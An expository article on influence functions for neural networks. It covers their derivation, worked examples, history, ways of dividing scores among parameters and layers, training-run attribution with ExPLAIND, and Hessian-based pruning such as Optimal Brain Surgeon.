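# Influence functions for locating responsible parameters in large neural networks, and what they cost at billion-parameter scale

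## What is an influence function, and what does it explain?

An influence function is a formula that estimates how a fitted model would change if one of the examples it was fitted to were given slightly more or less weight. Statisticians developed it in the 1970s to study how much a single observation can change an estimate such as a mean or a regression line. Machine-learning researchers mostly use it to rank training examples by how much each one pushed a model towards or away from a particular output.

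An influence function estimates what one training example contributed to a model, using the existing model and no retraining. The direct method is to delete the example, train the model again and compare the two models. That takes a full training run per example, and training sets hold thousands to billions of examples. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought influence functions to deep learning. Its calculation first estimates how every parameter of the model would change, then how those changes would affect a prediction. Because the first step covers every parameter, the same mathematics can also help researchers investigate where in a network a behaviour is located.

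### Parameters, loss, gradient and Hessian

A neural network turns an input into an output by way of a long list of numbers that training adjusts. These numbers are its parameters, or weights. Let D be how many there are and θ the whole list. The loss L(z, θ) measures how badly the model with parameters θ does on an example z. For a language model, it is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. Training searches for the θ that makes the average loss over all N training examples as small as possible:

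J(θ) = (1/N) Σ L(zᵢ, θ)

Call the minimum θ*.

The gradient ∇L(z, θ) is a list of D slopes, one per parameter, each measuring how fast the loss on z rises as that parameter increases. At θ*, the minimum of the average loss, the slopes for a single example are usually nonzero, but each parameter's slopes cancel when averaged over all the examples.

The Hessian, H, is the D-by-D table of second derivatives of the average loss. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope for parameter i changes as parameter j changes. The diagonal entries give the curvature along each parameter, and the other entries show how parameters interact. Moving the parameters away from the minimum raises the average loss more in a direction of high curvature than an equal move in a direction of low curvature.

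### Deriving the formula

Give one example z a small extra weight ε. Training now minimises J(θ) + εL(z, θ), and the minimum moves to a new place, θ*(ε). The pulls cancel there too:

∇J(θ*(ε)) + ε∇L(z, θ*(ε)) = 0

Write Δ for the distance moved, θ*(ε) − θ*. When ε is small, Δ is small, and the gradient of J at the new point is roughly its old value plus HΔ. The old value was zero, so HΔ is all that remains. The gradient of L(z) has also changed a little, but that change comes multiplied by ε and is too small to matter. This leaves HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ*) ≈ 0, or

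Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹∇L(z, θ*)

Dividing the parameter change by ε gives the influence of z on the parameters, −H⁻¹∇L(z). The negative gradient is the direction that lowers the loss on z fastest. The inverse Hessian then stretches the movement in directions where it raises the loss on the other examples only slightly, and shrinks it where it raises that loss a lot. Deleting a training example removes its whole weight of 1/N, so ε = −1/N.

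A list of D small movements is hard to interpret. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, therefore carry the calculation one step further, as Koh and Liang had done, to some measurable quantity f(θ). The quantity belongs to a query, which is the model output to be explained: f might be the loss on a test image, or the log-probability of a given completion of a given prompt. By the chain rule, a small movement Δ changes f by about ∇f·Δ, and so the influence score of z on the query is

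I_f(z) = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

When f is a loss, a positive score means a training example is harmful, because giving it more weight raises the loss on the query, and a negative score means it is helpful. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) explains this convention. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), which applies the method to text classifiers, uses the opposite sign, so a positive score means the example is helpful.

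The computationally demanding step is the inverse-Hessian-vector product (IHVP), the inverse of the curvature matrix H applied to a gradient. Since H is symmetric, its inverse can be applied to either the query's gradient or the training example's gradient. Researchers normally compute the IHVP once for the query, then take its dot product with each training example's gradient. This requires far less computation than a separate IHVP for every example. Koh and Liang computed IHVPs with iterative solvers, without constructing H explicitly.

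The inverse Hessian changes which training examples count as helpful or harmful. Koh and Liang showed this with a logistic regression (a linear classifier) that told handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left out the Hessian and simply multiplied the two gradients, every training 7 was rated helpful for a test image of a 7 and every 1 harmful, because pixel values are never negative and so neither is the dot product of two images. With the inverse Hessian included, many of the harmful training images were 7s that the classifier treated as quite unlike the test image.

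### A four-number example

A model with one parameter θ and the loss ½(θ − z)² is fitted to the data 1, 2, 3 and 10. The average loss is smallest at the mean, so θ* = 4. The gradient for the example 10 is 4 − 10 = −6. The second derivative of each loss is 1, so H = 1. The influence of 10 on the parameter is therefore −1 × (−6) = 6. Dropping this example corresponds to ε = −1/4, so the predicted change in the estimate is −1.5. The actual change is −2, because the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2.

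| Example dropped | Change according to the formula | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.75 | +1.00 |
| 2 | +0.50 | +0.67 |
| 3 | +0.25 | +0.33 |
| 10 | −1.50 | −2.00 |

The model is simple enough to solve exactly. With extra weight ε on the example 10, the minimum is at (4 + 10ε)/(1 + ε), a change of 6ε/(1 + ε). The influence function approximates this change as 6ε, leaving out the denominator, which is the curvature of the reweighted loss. Dropping an example removes both its pull on the estimate and its share of the curvature, which falls from 1 with four examples to 3/4 with three. The influence function still uses the old curvature, so it underestimates the change.

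A Newton step jumps to the bottom of the parabola that matches the loss at the current point, using the curvature of the remaining data. Here it gives −1.5 ÷ ¾ = −2. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) point out in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* that one such step is exact whenever the loss is quadratic, as it is here. But each new deletion needs a new inverse Hessian, whereas the influence function reuses one inverse for all of them.

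The formula underestimates every change by the same factor, so it still ranks the four examples correctly. The missing factor is 1/(1 − h), where h is the example's leverage, roughly its share in determining the fit. Here each example has h = 1/4, so the factor is 4/3. For a plain mean of 55,000 numbers, it would be 55,000/54,999, which is negligible. In a regression, leverage varies between examples, so the factor does too, and the ranking isn't always correct. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, restored the factor and compared both versions with actual refitting, using logistic regressions for image, spam and audio classification from which they removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training data. The plain formula typically underestimated the effect, while the rescaled one came close to it. The gap grew as the number of parameters approached or exceeded the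 number of examples.

Scores for a query use another straight-line approximation, in f. Suppose the query is a new observation of 2, with loss ½(4 − 2)² = 2. Its gradient is 2 and the score of the example 10 is 12, so dropping that example should lower the query's loss by 3. But the loss can't fall by more than 2, and it actually falls to zero because the new estimate is exactly 2. The prediction is wrong because scores estimate slope, and deleting one of four examples is a large step.

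### From robust statistics to deep learning

Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, described the influence function as essentially the first derivative of an estimator. An estimator, such as the mean, turns a distribution of data into a number. The influence function measures how fast that number changes when a small share ε of a single point is mixed into the distribution, leaving the rest with a share of 1 − ε. *rSDNet* (2026), on training networks with mislabelled data, still uses this definition. The original purpose was to rate estimators. *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences* (2026) describes an estimator as robust if its influence function is bounded. If it is unbounded, even a tiny contamination can do unlimited damage when the stray point lies far enough away. The mean is not robust in this sense, because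 in the example above, where the mean is 4, the influence of a point z is z − 4, which grows without limit.

In 1972, Louis Jaeckel worked out much the same idea as Hampel and called it the infinitesimal jackknife. Huber's *The 1972 Wald Lecture Robust Statistics* already listed the influence curve among the basic tools of the field.

A separate line of work used influence to examine the data. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, proposed a measure of how much each data point contributes to a least-squares fit. Cook and Weisberg (1980), in *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression*, argued that analysts should look for the few cases that may largely determine a fitted model. Their data sets were tiny by present standards. Koh and Liang mention one with 24 observations and 10 parameters. Cook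 (1986) granted that the influence curve had helped in designing robust estimators but thought it might hinder more than help in diagnosing individual cases.

Koh and Liang took their formula for the parameter change from Cook and Weisberg's *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (1982). They added a way to compute it for models with many more parameters, and evidence that it was still meaningful for those models.

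### Tests against actual retraining

Koh and Liang's cleanest test used logistic regression on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The model had 7,840 parameters and 55,000 training images. A mild penalty on large weights kept the loss strictly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single minimum, as the derivation assumes. They picked a test image that the model got wrong, computed the score of every training image, and took the 500 with the largest scores, positive or negative. They then retrained the model without each of the 500 in turn and measured the actual change in the loss on the test image. Predicted and actual changes matched closely. A randomised estimate of the IHVP did nearly as well, even though it took less computation and drew fewer samples than there were training images.

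The derivation also assumes the loss can be differentiated twice, which isn't true for some models. A linear support vector machine (SVM) uses the hinge loss, which is zero for examples classified correctly with room to spare and rises in a straight line for the rest. Its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it doesn't exist. Influence scores computed directly on this loss greatly overestimated the effect of removing examples. When Koh and Liang kept the trained weights but calculated influence with a slightly rounded version of the loss, the correlation with actual retraining over the 100 most influential examples rose to 0.95. This also matters for neural networks, many of which contain similar kinks.

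### When the model is not at a minimum

The assumptions fail more seriously for deep networks than for these two models. A large network usually has many equally good minima joined by flat directions. The curvature is zero along a flat direction, so H has no inverse; *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) treats this as a known property of neural networks. Engineers also stop training before the model reaches a minimum, to save money or avoid overfitting, so the loss may curve downwards in some directions. Negative curvature flips the sign of the estimated parameter change along such a direction, so the formula predicts that giving an example more weight moves the parameters along it towards higher loss on that example.

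The usual fix has two parts. The first is damping, which adds a small constant λ to every diagonal entry of the curvature matrix and so raises the curvature in every direction by λ. With λ = 0.01, the multiplier on the gradient barely changes in a direction with curvature 1, but it falls from 10,000 to about 99 in a direction with curvature 0.0001. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, explain damping as a penalty on the squared distance from the trained parameters, which keeps the model near them. The drawback is that damping also shrinks the estimated effects. In the four-number example, λ = 0.5 would shrink the estimated effect of dropping 10 from −1.5 to −1.

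Koh and Liang tested damping on a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters. They trained it on a tenth of MNIST for 500,000 steps, but it had not converged, since another 500,000 steps would lower the training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. The Hessian was not positive definite (the loss was flat or curved downwards in some directions), so they added a damping term of λ = 0.01. For the 100 most influential training images, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss was 0.86.

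That is a good result for a model that breaks the assumptions, but a narrow one. The network is tiny, and a correlation shows that the predictions rise and fall with the actual effects but gives little evidence that they are the right size. The retraining also continued from the trained parameters for 30,000 steps instead of starting from scratch, and a local formula has the best chance of matching that kind of retraining. Later work found much poorer agreement in deeper networks.

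Koh and Liang give a reason why stopping training early need not spoil the ranking of examples. If the model has not reached the minimum, a Newton step after reweighting an example has one part that comes from the unfinished training and another that comes from the example. The first part is the same whichever example gains weight, so it cancels when one compares examples.

The other part of the repair replaces the Hessian. Damping alone works only if λ is larger than the worst negative curvature, and a λ that large can swamp everything else. The Gauss-Newton Hessian, G, removes the negative curvature at its source. It treats the network's outputs as a straight-line function of the parameters and keeps only the curvature of the loss as a function of those outputs:

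G = average of JᵀH_yJ

Here J is the table of slopes of the outputs with respect to the parameters (not to be confused with the average loss J(θ)), and H_y is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs. The common losses are convex in the outputs, so G never has negative curvature, although it can still be flat in places. With any positive λ added, G + λI (where I is the identity matrix) always has an inverse, and the score becomes

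I_f(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

evaluated at whatever parameters training ended with. People still call the costly step an inverse-Hessian-vector product, though the matrix is no longer the Hessian. The quantity under estimate has changed too. Bae and colleagues show that this version does not approximate retraining from scratch. It approximates the response of a model that must stay close, in both its parameters and its outputs, to the one already trained.

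### What the scores told Koh and Liang

After checking the influence formula, Koh and Liang used it to compare two classifiers trained to tell dogs from fish, with 900 training images of each. One was Inception v3, a large image network, with all but the top layer frozen. The other was an SVM with a radial basis function kernel, which classifies an image by its pixel-by-pixel closeness to training images. They compared how training images influenced each classifier on a test image of a fish that both classified correctly. For the SVM, influence shrank with pixel distance, so nearby fish helped, nearby dogs hurt, and distant images had little effect. For Inception, influence depended much less on pixel distance. The most helpful images shared the markings of a clownfish, and dogs could help as well as hurt. In the revised text of *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*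 (2017), the fifth most helpful training image is a dog.

The comparison is persuasive about how the two classifiers differ, but it is weaker evidence about deep networks. Freezing everything below the top layer turns the trained part of Inception into a logistic regression on fixed features, which is a convex problem where the formula is known to work.

They also used a variant of the score to try to make the same frozen network misclassify images. The score determined how to alter the pixels of a training image, by amounts too small to see, to raise the loss on a chosen test image after retraining. Changing one of the 1,800 training images flipped the prediction on 335 of the 591 test images that the model had originally classified correctly. Changing ten flipped all but one. Because these results were measured on the retrained model, they are a fairly direct check that the scores identify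 changes to training images that affect the model's predictions.

### Training examples, not parameters

The published method identifies influential training examples rather than parameters. One of Koh and Liang's experiments shows how much the two can differ. They trained a logistic regression to predict whether diabetic patients would be readmitted to hospital, using 127 features of about 20,000 patients, after removing most of the children from the data. Three of the four remaining children had been readmitted, and the model misjudged many children in the test set. Inspecting the weights did not reveal the cause, because 14 other features had larger weights than the one marking a patient as a child. The influence scores for a misjudged child did reveal it, since each of the four training children was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patient.

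So a large weight was a poor guide to what had gone wrong, and the scores were a good guide to which data had caused it. Yet the scores had passed through the weights to get there. The vector −H⁻¹∇L(z) has D entries, each an estimate of how far one parameter would move if z gained weight, and the gradient of the query has D entries saying how much each of those movements matters. The influence score is the sum of the D products:

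I_f(z) = Σⱼ (∇f)ⱼ × (−H⁻¹∇L(z))ⱼ

Koh and Liang report only the total influence, which is the sum of one term for each parameter the calculation covers. A parameter-level analysis starts from those individual terms.

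## How can an influence score be divided among the parameters?

An influence calculation yields two numbers that could serve as the score of a single parameter. The first is the parameter's estimated movement, its entry in −H⁻¹∇L(z), which describes what z does to the model and does not depend on the query. The second is the parameter's term in the influence score, which is the movement multiplied by the slope of the query's measured quantity f. This term is specific to one query, and it is natural to call it the parameter's share of the score. Neither number is the effect of deleting the weight, which needs a different calculation.

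### Movements and shares

A parameter can move a long way and still have little effect on the query. Suppose one parameter moves by 0.5 and f has a slope of 0.001 along it, while another moves by 0.01 and f has a slope of 2. Multiplying movement by slope gives shares of 0.0005 and 0.02. The second parameter's share is forty times larger, even though it moves only a fiftieth as far.

The inverse Hessian makes such mismatches likely. As Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan explain in *Steering by Influence* (2026), the largest movements tend to lie in directions that hardly affect the model's predictions on its reference data. If the query resembles that data, f will often be nearly flat in the same directions.

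Movements also depend on the units of the parameters. Fisher, Liu and colleagues (2022) note in *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics* that describing the same model with new parameters θ′ = Aθ, where A is any invertible matrix, multiplies the movement vector by A. Many neural networks allow such changes without any change in what they compute. For example, a ReLU unit outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise, so doubling every weight and bias feeding into the unit and halving every weight leading out of it leaves the network's outputs the same. Without damping, the estimated movement then doubles for the incoming weights and halves for the outgoing ones, which makes it risky to compare movements across layers.

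Shares avoid this particular problem because the slope of f halves wherever the movement doubles. Fisher and colleagues avoided it differently when measuring the error in an estimated movement. They measured an error vector m by its Hessian-weighted length, √(mᵀHm), which stays the same under any invertible A.

### Two answers for one score

Shares have a problem of their own. Write q for the query gradient with the minus sign absorbed, so that q = −∇f, and r for the training gradient ∇L(z). The influence score is then

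I = qᵀH⁻¹r

One can apply the inverse to r and multiply the result by q, entry by entry. One can equally apply it to q and multiply by r. The total is the same but the entries usually aren't. Take two parameters with

H = [[2, 1], [1, 2]], q = (1, 0), r = (1, 1)

for which H⁻¹ = ⅓ × [[2, −1], [−1, 2]].

| | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated movement, −H⁻¹r | −1/3 | −1/3 | |
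| Shares with the inverse applied to r | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Shares with the inverse applied to q | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1/3 |

With the inverse applied to r, parameter 2 gets nothing because the query's f does not depend on it directly, even though it moves exactly as far as parameter 1. Parameter 2 gets −1/3 if the inverse is applied to q instead. Here r can be read as a list of the pushes that the training example exerts on the parameters, and each entry of H⁻¹q measures how f responds to a unit push on one parameter once all of them have settled. Such a push on parameter 2 alone would move it by −2/3 and, because the curvature couples the two parameters, would also move parameter 1 by +1/3. Since f falls as parameter 1 rises, this push lowers f by 1/3.

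An influence score can be split by movement, which credits the parameters that move, or by push, which credits the parameters the training gradient acted on. Both splits describe the same event correctly. The split by movement seems better suited to finding where in the trained network a changed behaviour sits, but the usual order of calculation applies the inverse to the query gradient, which produces the split by push.

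For parameter j, the share by movement minus the share by push is

Σₖ (H⁻¹)ⱼₖ (qⱼrₖ − rⱼqₖ)

The term with k = j is zero. Every other term reappears with the opposite sign in the formula for parameter k, so the two splits differ by transfers between pairs of parameters. The example has one transfer, of 1/3. If the Hessian were diagonal, there would be no transfers, and both splits would assign qⱼrⱼ/Hⱼⱼ to parameter j. The parameters of a neural network interact, so the choice of split matters in practice.

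Other splits are also possible. Averaging the two above gives (1/2, −1/6), and applying the square root of the inverse to both q and r gives roughly (0.46, −0.12). Each pair sums to 1/3, and the definition of an influence score gives no reason to prefer one of them.

### Why block totals are better behaved

The ambiguity largely goes away for groups of parameters. A parameter block is a group that one scores together, such as a weight matrix, an attention head or a transformer layer. Suppose the curvature is block-diagonal, meaning that the entries of H linking different blocks are all zero. The inverse is then block-diagonal too, and the score becomes a sum with one term per block:

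I = Σ_b q_bᵀH_b⁻¹r_b

Here q_b, r_b and H_b are the parts of q, r and H that belong to block b. Each term is a single number, and it is the same whether H_b⁻¹ is applied to q_b or to r_b. This is because transfers between parameters in the same block cancel in the block's sum, and there are no transfers between blocks, since the entries of H⁻¹ linking them are zero. Grosse and colleagues use this property, with the damped Gauss-Newton Hessian in place of H, to attribute influence to individual layers of a language model.

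Real networks are not block-diagonal, so treating them as if they were can change the total score. If each parameter in the example above is its own block, the two off-diagonal 1s become zero. Both splits then give (1/2, 0), which removes the ambiguity but raises the total from 1/3 to 1/2. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) explains that the discarded entries of the Gauss-Newton Hessian measure how similarly two blocks move the model's outputs. Two layers overlap in this sense if they can produce much the same change in the output. The block-diagonal calculation removes the ambiguity by ignoring this overlap, which the full calculation takes into account.

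Some uses of layer totals are less exposed to this error than others. Dixon and colleagues use them for activation steering, which changes a language model's behaviour by shifting its internal activations while it runs. To steer towards a concept, they collect example texts that express it and use the layer totals to weight each text separately at each layer, since a text can be highly influential at one layer and negligible at another. They standardise the scores within each layer, so the method ranks texts at a given layer without comparing layers. It did better than existing transport-based steering, which weights the texts equally, at suppressing toxic text, inducing a chosen concept and making answers more truthful. These results are encouraging for the weights but are only indirect evidence for the layer totals.

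### Changing coordinates inside a block

Block totals would still have an advantage over individual shares even if computing the shares took no compute, because the individual weights of a block often depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. For example, an attention head multiplies its inputs by a value matrix and later by an output matrix, with only a weighted average over tokens in between. Multiplying the value matrix by any invertible matrix of the right size, and the output matrix by its inverse, can change every number in both matrices without changing what the head computes. A score for one of those numbers is therefore little evidence about the head unless the score stays the same under such a change.

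The individual shares change when the coordinates are rotated. In the two-parameter example, a 45-degree rotation gives new coordinates that are the sum and difference of the two parameters, each divided by √2. The Hessian becomes diagonal, with entries 3 and 1, the query gradient becomes (1/√2, 1/√2) and the training gradient becomes (√2, 0). The shares are now (1/3, 0) however they are calculated, but the coordinate that receives the whole score combines both original parameters.

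The block total does survive. Replace a block's parameters θ_b by Aθ_b. Its gradients become A⁻ᵀq_b and A⁻ᵀr_b, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse, and its Hessian becomes A⁻ᵀH_bA⁻¹, whose inverse is AH_b⁻¹Aᵀ. In the product, every A cancels:

(A⁻ᵀq_b)ᵀ (AH_b⁻¹Aᵀ) (A⁻ᵀr_b) = q_bᵀH_b⁻¹r_b

So, without damping, an invertible linear change of coordinates inside the block does not alter its total. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) states a more general result for the Fisher information matrix, which coincides with the Gauss-Newton Hessian for many common losses. With the exact matrix, no smooth invertible change of parameters, even a nonlinear one, alters the product of gradient, inverse matrix and gradient. The paper itself uses an approximation that takes less compute, and for this it proves invariance only when each layer is rescaled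 by a constant. Approximating the matrix inside a block can therefore lose some of the guarantee.

Damping loses some of it too. Adding λI to the transformed Hessian gives, after the same algebra,

q_bᵀ(H_b + λAᵀA)⁻¹r_b

This equals the original damped total for every q_b and r_b only if AᵀA is the identity, which means A is a rotation or a reflection. In the two-parameter example with λ = 1, the damped score is 1/4. Doubling the scale of parameter 1 leaves the undamped score at 1/3 but changes the damped score to 2/17, or about 0.12.

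This happens because λI penalizes a unit of movement equally in every coordinate, so the score depends on how each coordinate is scaled. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) addresses a similar problem in Hessian-based measures of how flat a minimum is, and restores invariance by transforming the measure of distance along with the parameters. The same remedy works here, since the score does not change if the damping term becomes λA⁻ᵀA⁻¹ in the new coordinates. But this requires everyone to agree on the original coordinates, and someone who receives a rescaled network cannot know what they were.

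The boundaries between blocks still have to be chosen. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) starts from the observation that a network's parameters form a single vector with no obvious division into parts. Its method looks for vectors that add up to this one, chosen so that the network needs as few of them as possible for any given input. Such a component can mix many weights, whereas the network's designers chose the division into matrices and layers. Block totals are stable for any division in which the curvature between blocks is small enough to ignore.

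### Following the whole training run

*ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2026) divides up the actual changes made during training, whereas the methods described so far divide up a hypothetical change to a finished model. It needs no inverse Hessian and scores every combination of parameter, training step and training example.

It rests on an identity. Over one training step, from parameters θₛ to θₛ₊₁, the change in an output f is exactly

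f(θₛ₊₁) − f(θₛ) = Σⱼ ḡₛⱼ × (θₛ₊₁,ⱼ − θₛ,ⱼ)

where ḡₛⱼ is the slope of f along parameter j, averaged over the straight line between the two sets of parameters. The other factor is the movement of parameter j, which the optimiser determines. AdamW, a standard optimiser for language models, keeps a running average of past gradients, divides it by a separate number for each parameter, and also shrinks every weight slightly (weight decay). The running average is a weighted sum of gradients from individual examples, so the movement divides by example as well. The score for step s, parameter j and training example k is

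ψ(s, j, k) = ḡₛⱼ × Σᵢ aₛᵢₖ (∂L(zₖ, θᵢ)/∂θⱼ) / vₛⱼ

The sum runs over the steps i up to s whose batch contained example k. The factor aₛᵢₖ combines the learning rate, the example's weight in its batch and the fading weight of older gradients, and vₛⱼ is AdamW's divisor for parameter j. Adding everything up recovers the final output:

f(θ_N) = f(θ₀) − Σₛ Σⱼ Σₖ ψ(s, j, k) − (weight-decay terms)

Here N is the number of training steps, and the weight-decay terms can be split among steps and parameters but not among examples. The identity extends a result that Bell and colleagues proved in 2023 for simpler forms of gradient descent. Summing ψ over the parameters in a layer gives a score for that layer, and summing over steps, examples or both gives coarser scores.

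The problem of two answers doesn't arise within a single training step. AdamW rescales each parameter's gradient separately, so changing one parameter's gradient changes only that parameter's update. Parameters still interact, but the interactions appear in the gradients of later steps. Layer totals also need no block-diagonal approximation, because the movement is recorded rather than estimated.

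The method instead needs a record of training: the parameters after each update, the members of each batch, the learning rates and AdamW's running averages. One can recompute the example gradients from the saved parameters. Storing every score would take memory proportional to the product of the numbers of steps, parameters, examples and outputs, so Eichin and colleagues use two shortcuts. If they want only layer and step scores, they add up the gradients over the training data before multiplying by the slopes, which doesn't change those scores. They can also skip steps. On a small image classifier, keeping only the 60% of steps that most changed the loss on held-out images still closely reproduced the model's predictions. However, if they skip steps, they can no longer trace the part of each movement due to older gradients exactly to individual examples.

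They checked the identity on three small models. They had to compute the averaged slope numerically from points along each line, so the accuracy depends on how many points they used.

| Model | Task | Agreement with the model's decisions, 10 points | Agreement, 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | MNIST digits | 99.8% | 100% |
| ResNet-9 | Cats and dogs from CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 100% |
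| One-layer Transformer | Addition modulo 113 | 74.8% | 100% |

Perfect agreement between the summed parameter scores and the total influence score confirms that the sum is right. Because the identity guarantees this total however the model works inside, the agreement is not evidence that each score measures what we want it to measure.

A pruning test comes closer to checking the scores themselves. The test kept the highest-scoring weights of the MNIST network and set the rest to zero, except in the output layer. With 70% to 99% of the weights removed, accuracy was comparable to that of an established method that prunes by weight size and retrains after each round. The outputs also stayed closer to those of the original network, but retraining changes the surviving weights and would be expected to move the other method's outputs away from the original. The comparable accuracy without retraining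 is better evidence that the scores identify weights the network relies on.

The Transformer was a case of grokking, in which a model memorises its training data and much later begins to generalise. It had nearly memorised its training set by step 800 and reached 100% on the test set at step 1,939. The layer scores pointed to the decoder, the final layer, during memorisation, then to the attention and middle layers, and only late on to the input embedding. Eichin and colleagues tested this account by copying the trained attention layer and first linear layer into an otherwise random model. The new model generalised within 200 steps and skipped the memorising phase. Copying the attention layer alone had the same effect. These interventions support the account of which layers held the reusable part of the solution, but they test whole layers and do not show whether the individual scores within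 a layer are right.

The largest model they tried was EuroLLM-1.7B, a multilingual language model with 1.7 billion parameters. Only 37 checkpoints from the first phase of its training were available, so they simulated one update from each, using a single batch of 3,072 text sequences in 35 languages. This took about 15 minutes per checkpoint on one H100 GPU. The scores reproduced an average loss change of 6.05 × 10⁻⁴ with an average error of 4.46 × 10⁻⁸. By these scores, most of the early improvement came from the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately, and the attention layers contributed a larger share after about step 60,000. The calculation is therefore feasible at this size, but it covers only 37 simulated steps from a much longer run, with the examples pooled, and no transplant experiment supports the result.

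The scores did poorly at predicting the effects of changing the training data. Eichin and colleagues retrained on random subsets of the data and measured how well the summed scores predicted the new outputs. On the CIFAR model, the correlation was 0.06. TracIn and TRAK, two gradient-based methods that need less compute, each reached 0.05. On MNIST, TRAK did better than the summed scores except when the retraining left out a single example.

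The two-parameter example suggests one reason. Suppose training starts at the old minimum, with an extra weight of 0.01 on z, and uses plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1, treating r as constant. The parameters settle where f is higher by 0.01/3, or about 0.003, as the influence function predicts. But z still raises f by 0.001 at every step, while the rest of the data lowers it by nearly the same amount. Adding up z's contributions over 1,000 steps gives a total effect of 1, about 300 times the effect of its extra weight. The sum over all examples is still correct, because the other examples receive an almost equal negative score. A large score therefore means that an example's updates added up to a large change in this particular run, and removing the example would also remove the opposing updates from the other data.

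Eichin and colleagues warn that the scores are not causal, and they did not design them to predict the results of retraining. They also say the method often takes about as much computation as a training run. Applying it to the small models took about 20 hours on an H200 GPU, whereas training and retraining them took less than 5 hours on part of an older A100. The method starts from saved checkpoints, so it cannot analyse a model for which only the final weights exist.

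## How is the influence of a weight itself measured?

Another way to score a weight is to change it and keep the training data fixed, rather than give it a share of a training example's influence. The formulas for this come from pruning, which removes weights from a trained network to make it smaller or help it generalise. The simplest pruning rule removes the weights closest to zero. LeCun, Denker and Solla (1989), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, argued against treating size as importance. They used the second derivatives of the loss to estimate how much each deletion would increase it.

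### Optimal Brain Surgeon

Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, adjust the remaining weights after each deletion. If training has reached a minimum, the gradient is zero, and changing the weights by δ raises the loss by about ½δᵀHδ, where H is the Hessian of the loss. Deleting weight j requires δⱼ = −wⱼ. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon (OBS), finds the δ that meets this condition and raises the loss least.

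*Thanos* (2025), a paper on pruning language models, derives the answer with a Lagrange multiplier λ, an extra unknown that enforces the condition. Let eⱼ be the list with a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. At the smallest rise in loss,

Hδ + λeⱼ = 0, so δ = −λH⁻¹eⱼ

The condition δⱼ = −wⱼ gives λ = wⱼ/[H⁻¹]ⱼⱼ, and putting this δ into ½δᵀHδ gives

rise in loss = wⱼ² / (2[H⁻¹]ⱼⱼ)

The change δ in the weights is a column of the inverse Hessian, scaled so that it sets weight j to zero. An influence function applies the same inverse to the gradient of a training example.

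Optimal Brain Damage (OBD) keeps only the diagonal of the Hessian, which gives a rise of ½Hⱼⱼwⱼ². With H = [[2, 1], [1, 2]] and w₁ = 1, the two methods disagree about the cost of deleting weight 1:

| | Movement of weight 1 | Movement of weight 2 | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OBD | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| OBS | −1 | +0.5 | 0.75 |

The gap of 0.25 is the part of the loss increase that adjusting weight 2 can undo. After weight 1 is removed, the loss has a slope of −1 along weight 2. Increasing weight 2 by 0.5 brings that slope to zero and lowers the loss by 0.25. With a diagonal Hessian, there is no such slope, so adjusting weight 2 can't reduce the loss.

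For this quadratic loss, OBD's score is correct if weight 2 stays fixed, but adding the scores for several deletions gives the wrong total. If both weights equal 1, deleting both raises the loss by 3, while their OBD scores add up to 2.

The two methods can also rank weights differently. Suppose three weights all equal 1. Weights 1 and 2 each have curvature 2, with an off-diagonal entry of 1.9 between them, while weight 3 has curvature 1 and no link to the others. OBD scores them 1, 1 and 0.5, so it would delete weight 3. OBS scores them about 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, so it would delete weight 1 or 2, because adjusting either one can largely make up for removing the other. Deleting both would raise the loss by 3.9. A low OBS score can therefore mean that a weight is replaceable, even if the network relies on it now. *The Optimal BERT Surgeon* (2022) accounts for this by scoring weights that are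 to be removed together as a group.

Hassibi and Stork reported that pruning by size and OBD often removed the wrong weights. On a network trained on XOR, a logic function of two inputs, they found that only OBS deleted the correct weights every time. They also reported that a network they had pruned to 1,560 weights generalised better than Sejnowski and Rosenberg's earlier text-to-speech network, NETtalk, which used 18,000. These networks are small, and Hassibi and Stork were testing their own method, OBS. *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning* (2020) notes that pruning by size works extremely well in practice despite its simplicity.

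### One layer at a time

The full Hessian of a large language model is far too big to invert, so later pruning methods solve a smaller problem for each layer. A weight matrix W turns inputs X into outputs WX. One collects X by running some sample text through the model, then looks for a pruned matrix Ŵ that keeps the outputs as close as possible to the originals, by minimising

‖WX − ŴX‖²

*Compressing Language Models for Specialized Domains* (2025) credits this version of the problem to Frantar and Alistarh (2022). *OBS-Diff* (2025) explains that the problem splits into a separate one for each row of W, and that every row has the same Hessian, 2XXᵀ. A matrix with 4,096 inputs therefore needs only one 4,096-by-4,096 Hessian. Re-inverting it after every deletion would still take too long, so SparseGPT, a widely used method of this kind, fixes the order of deletions in advance.

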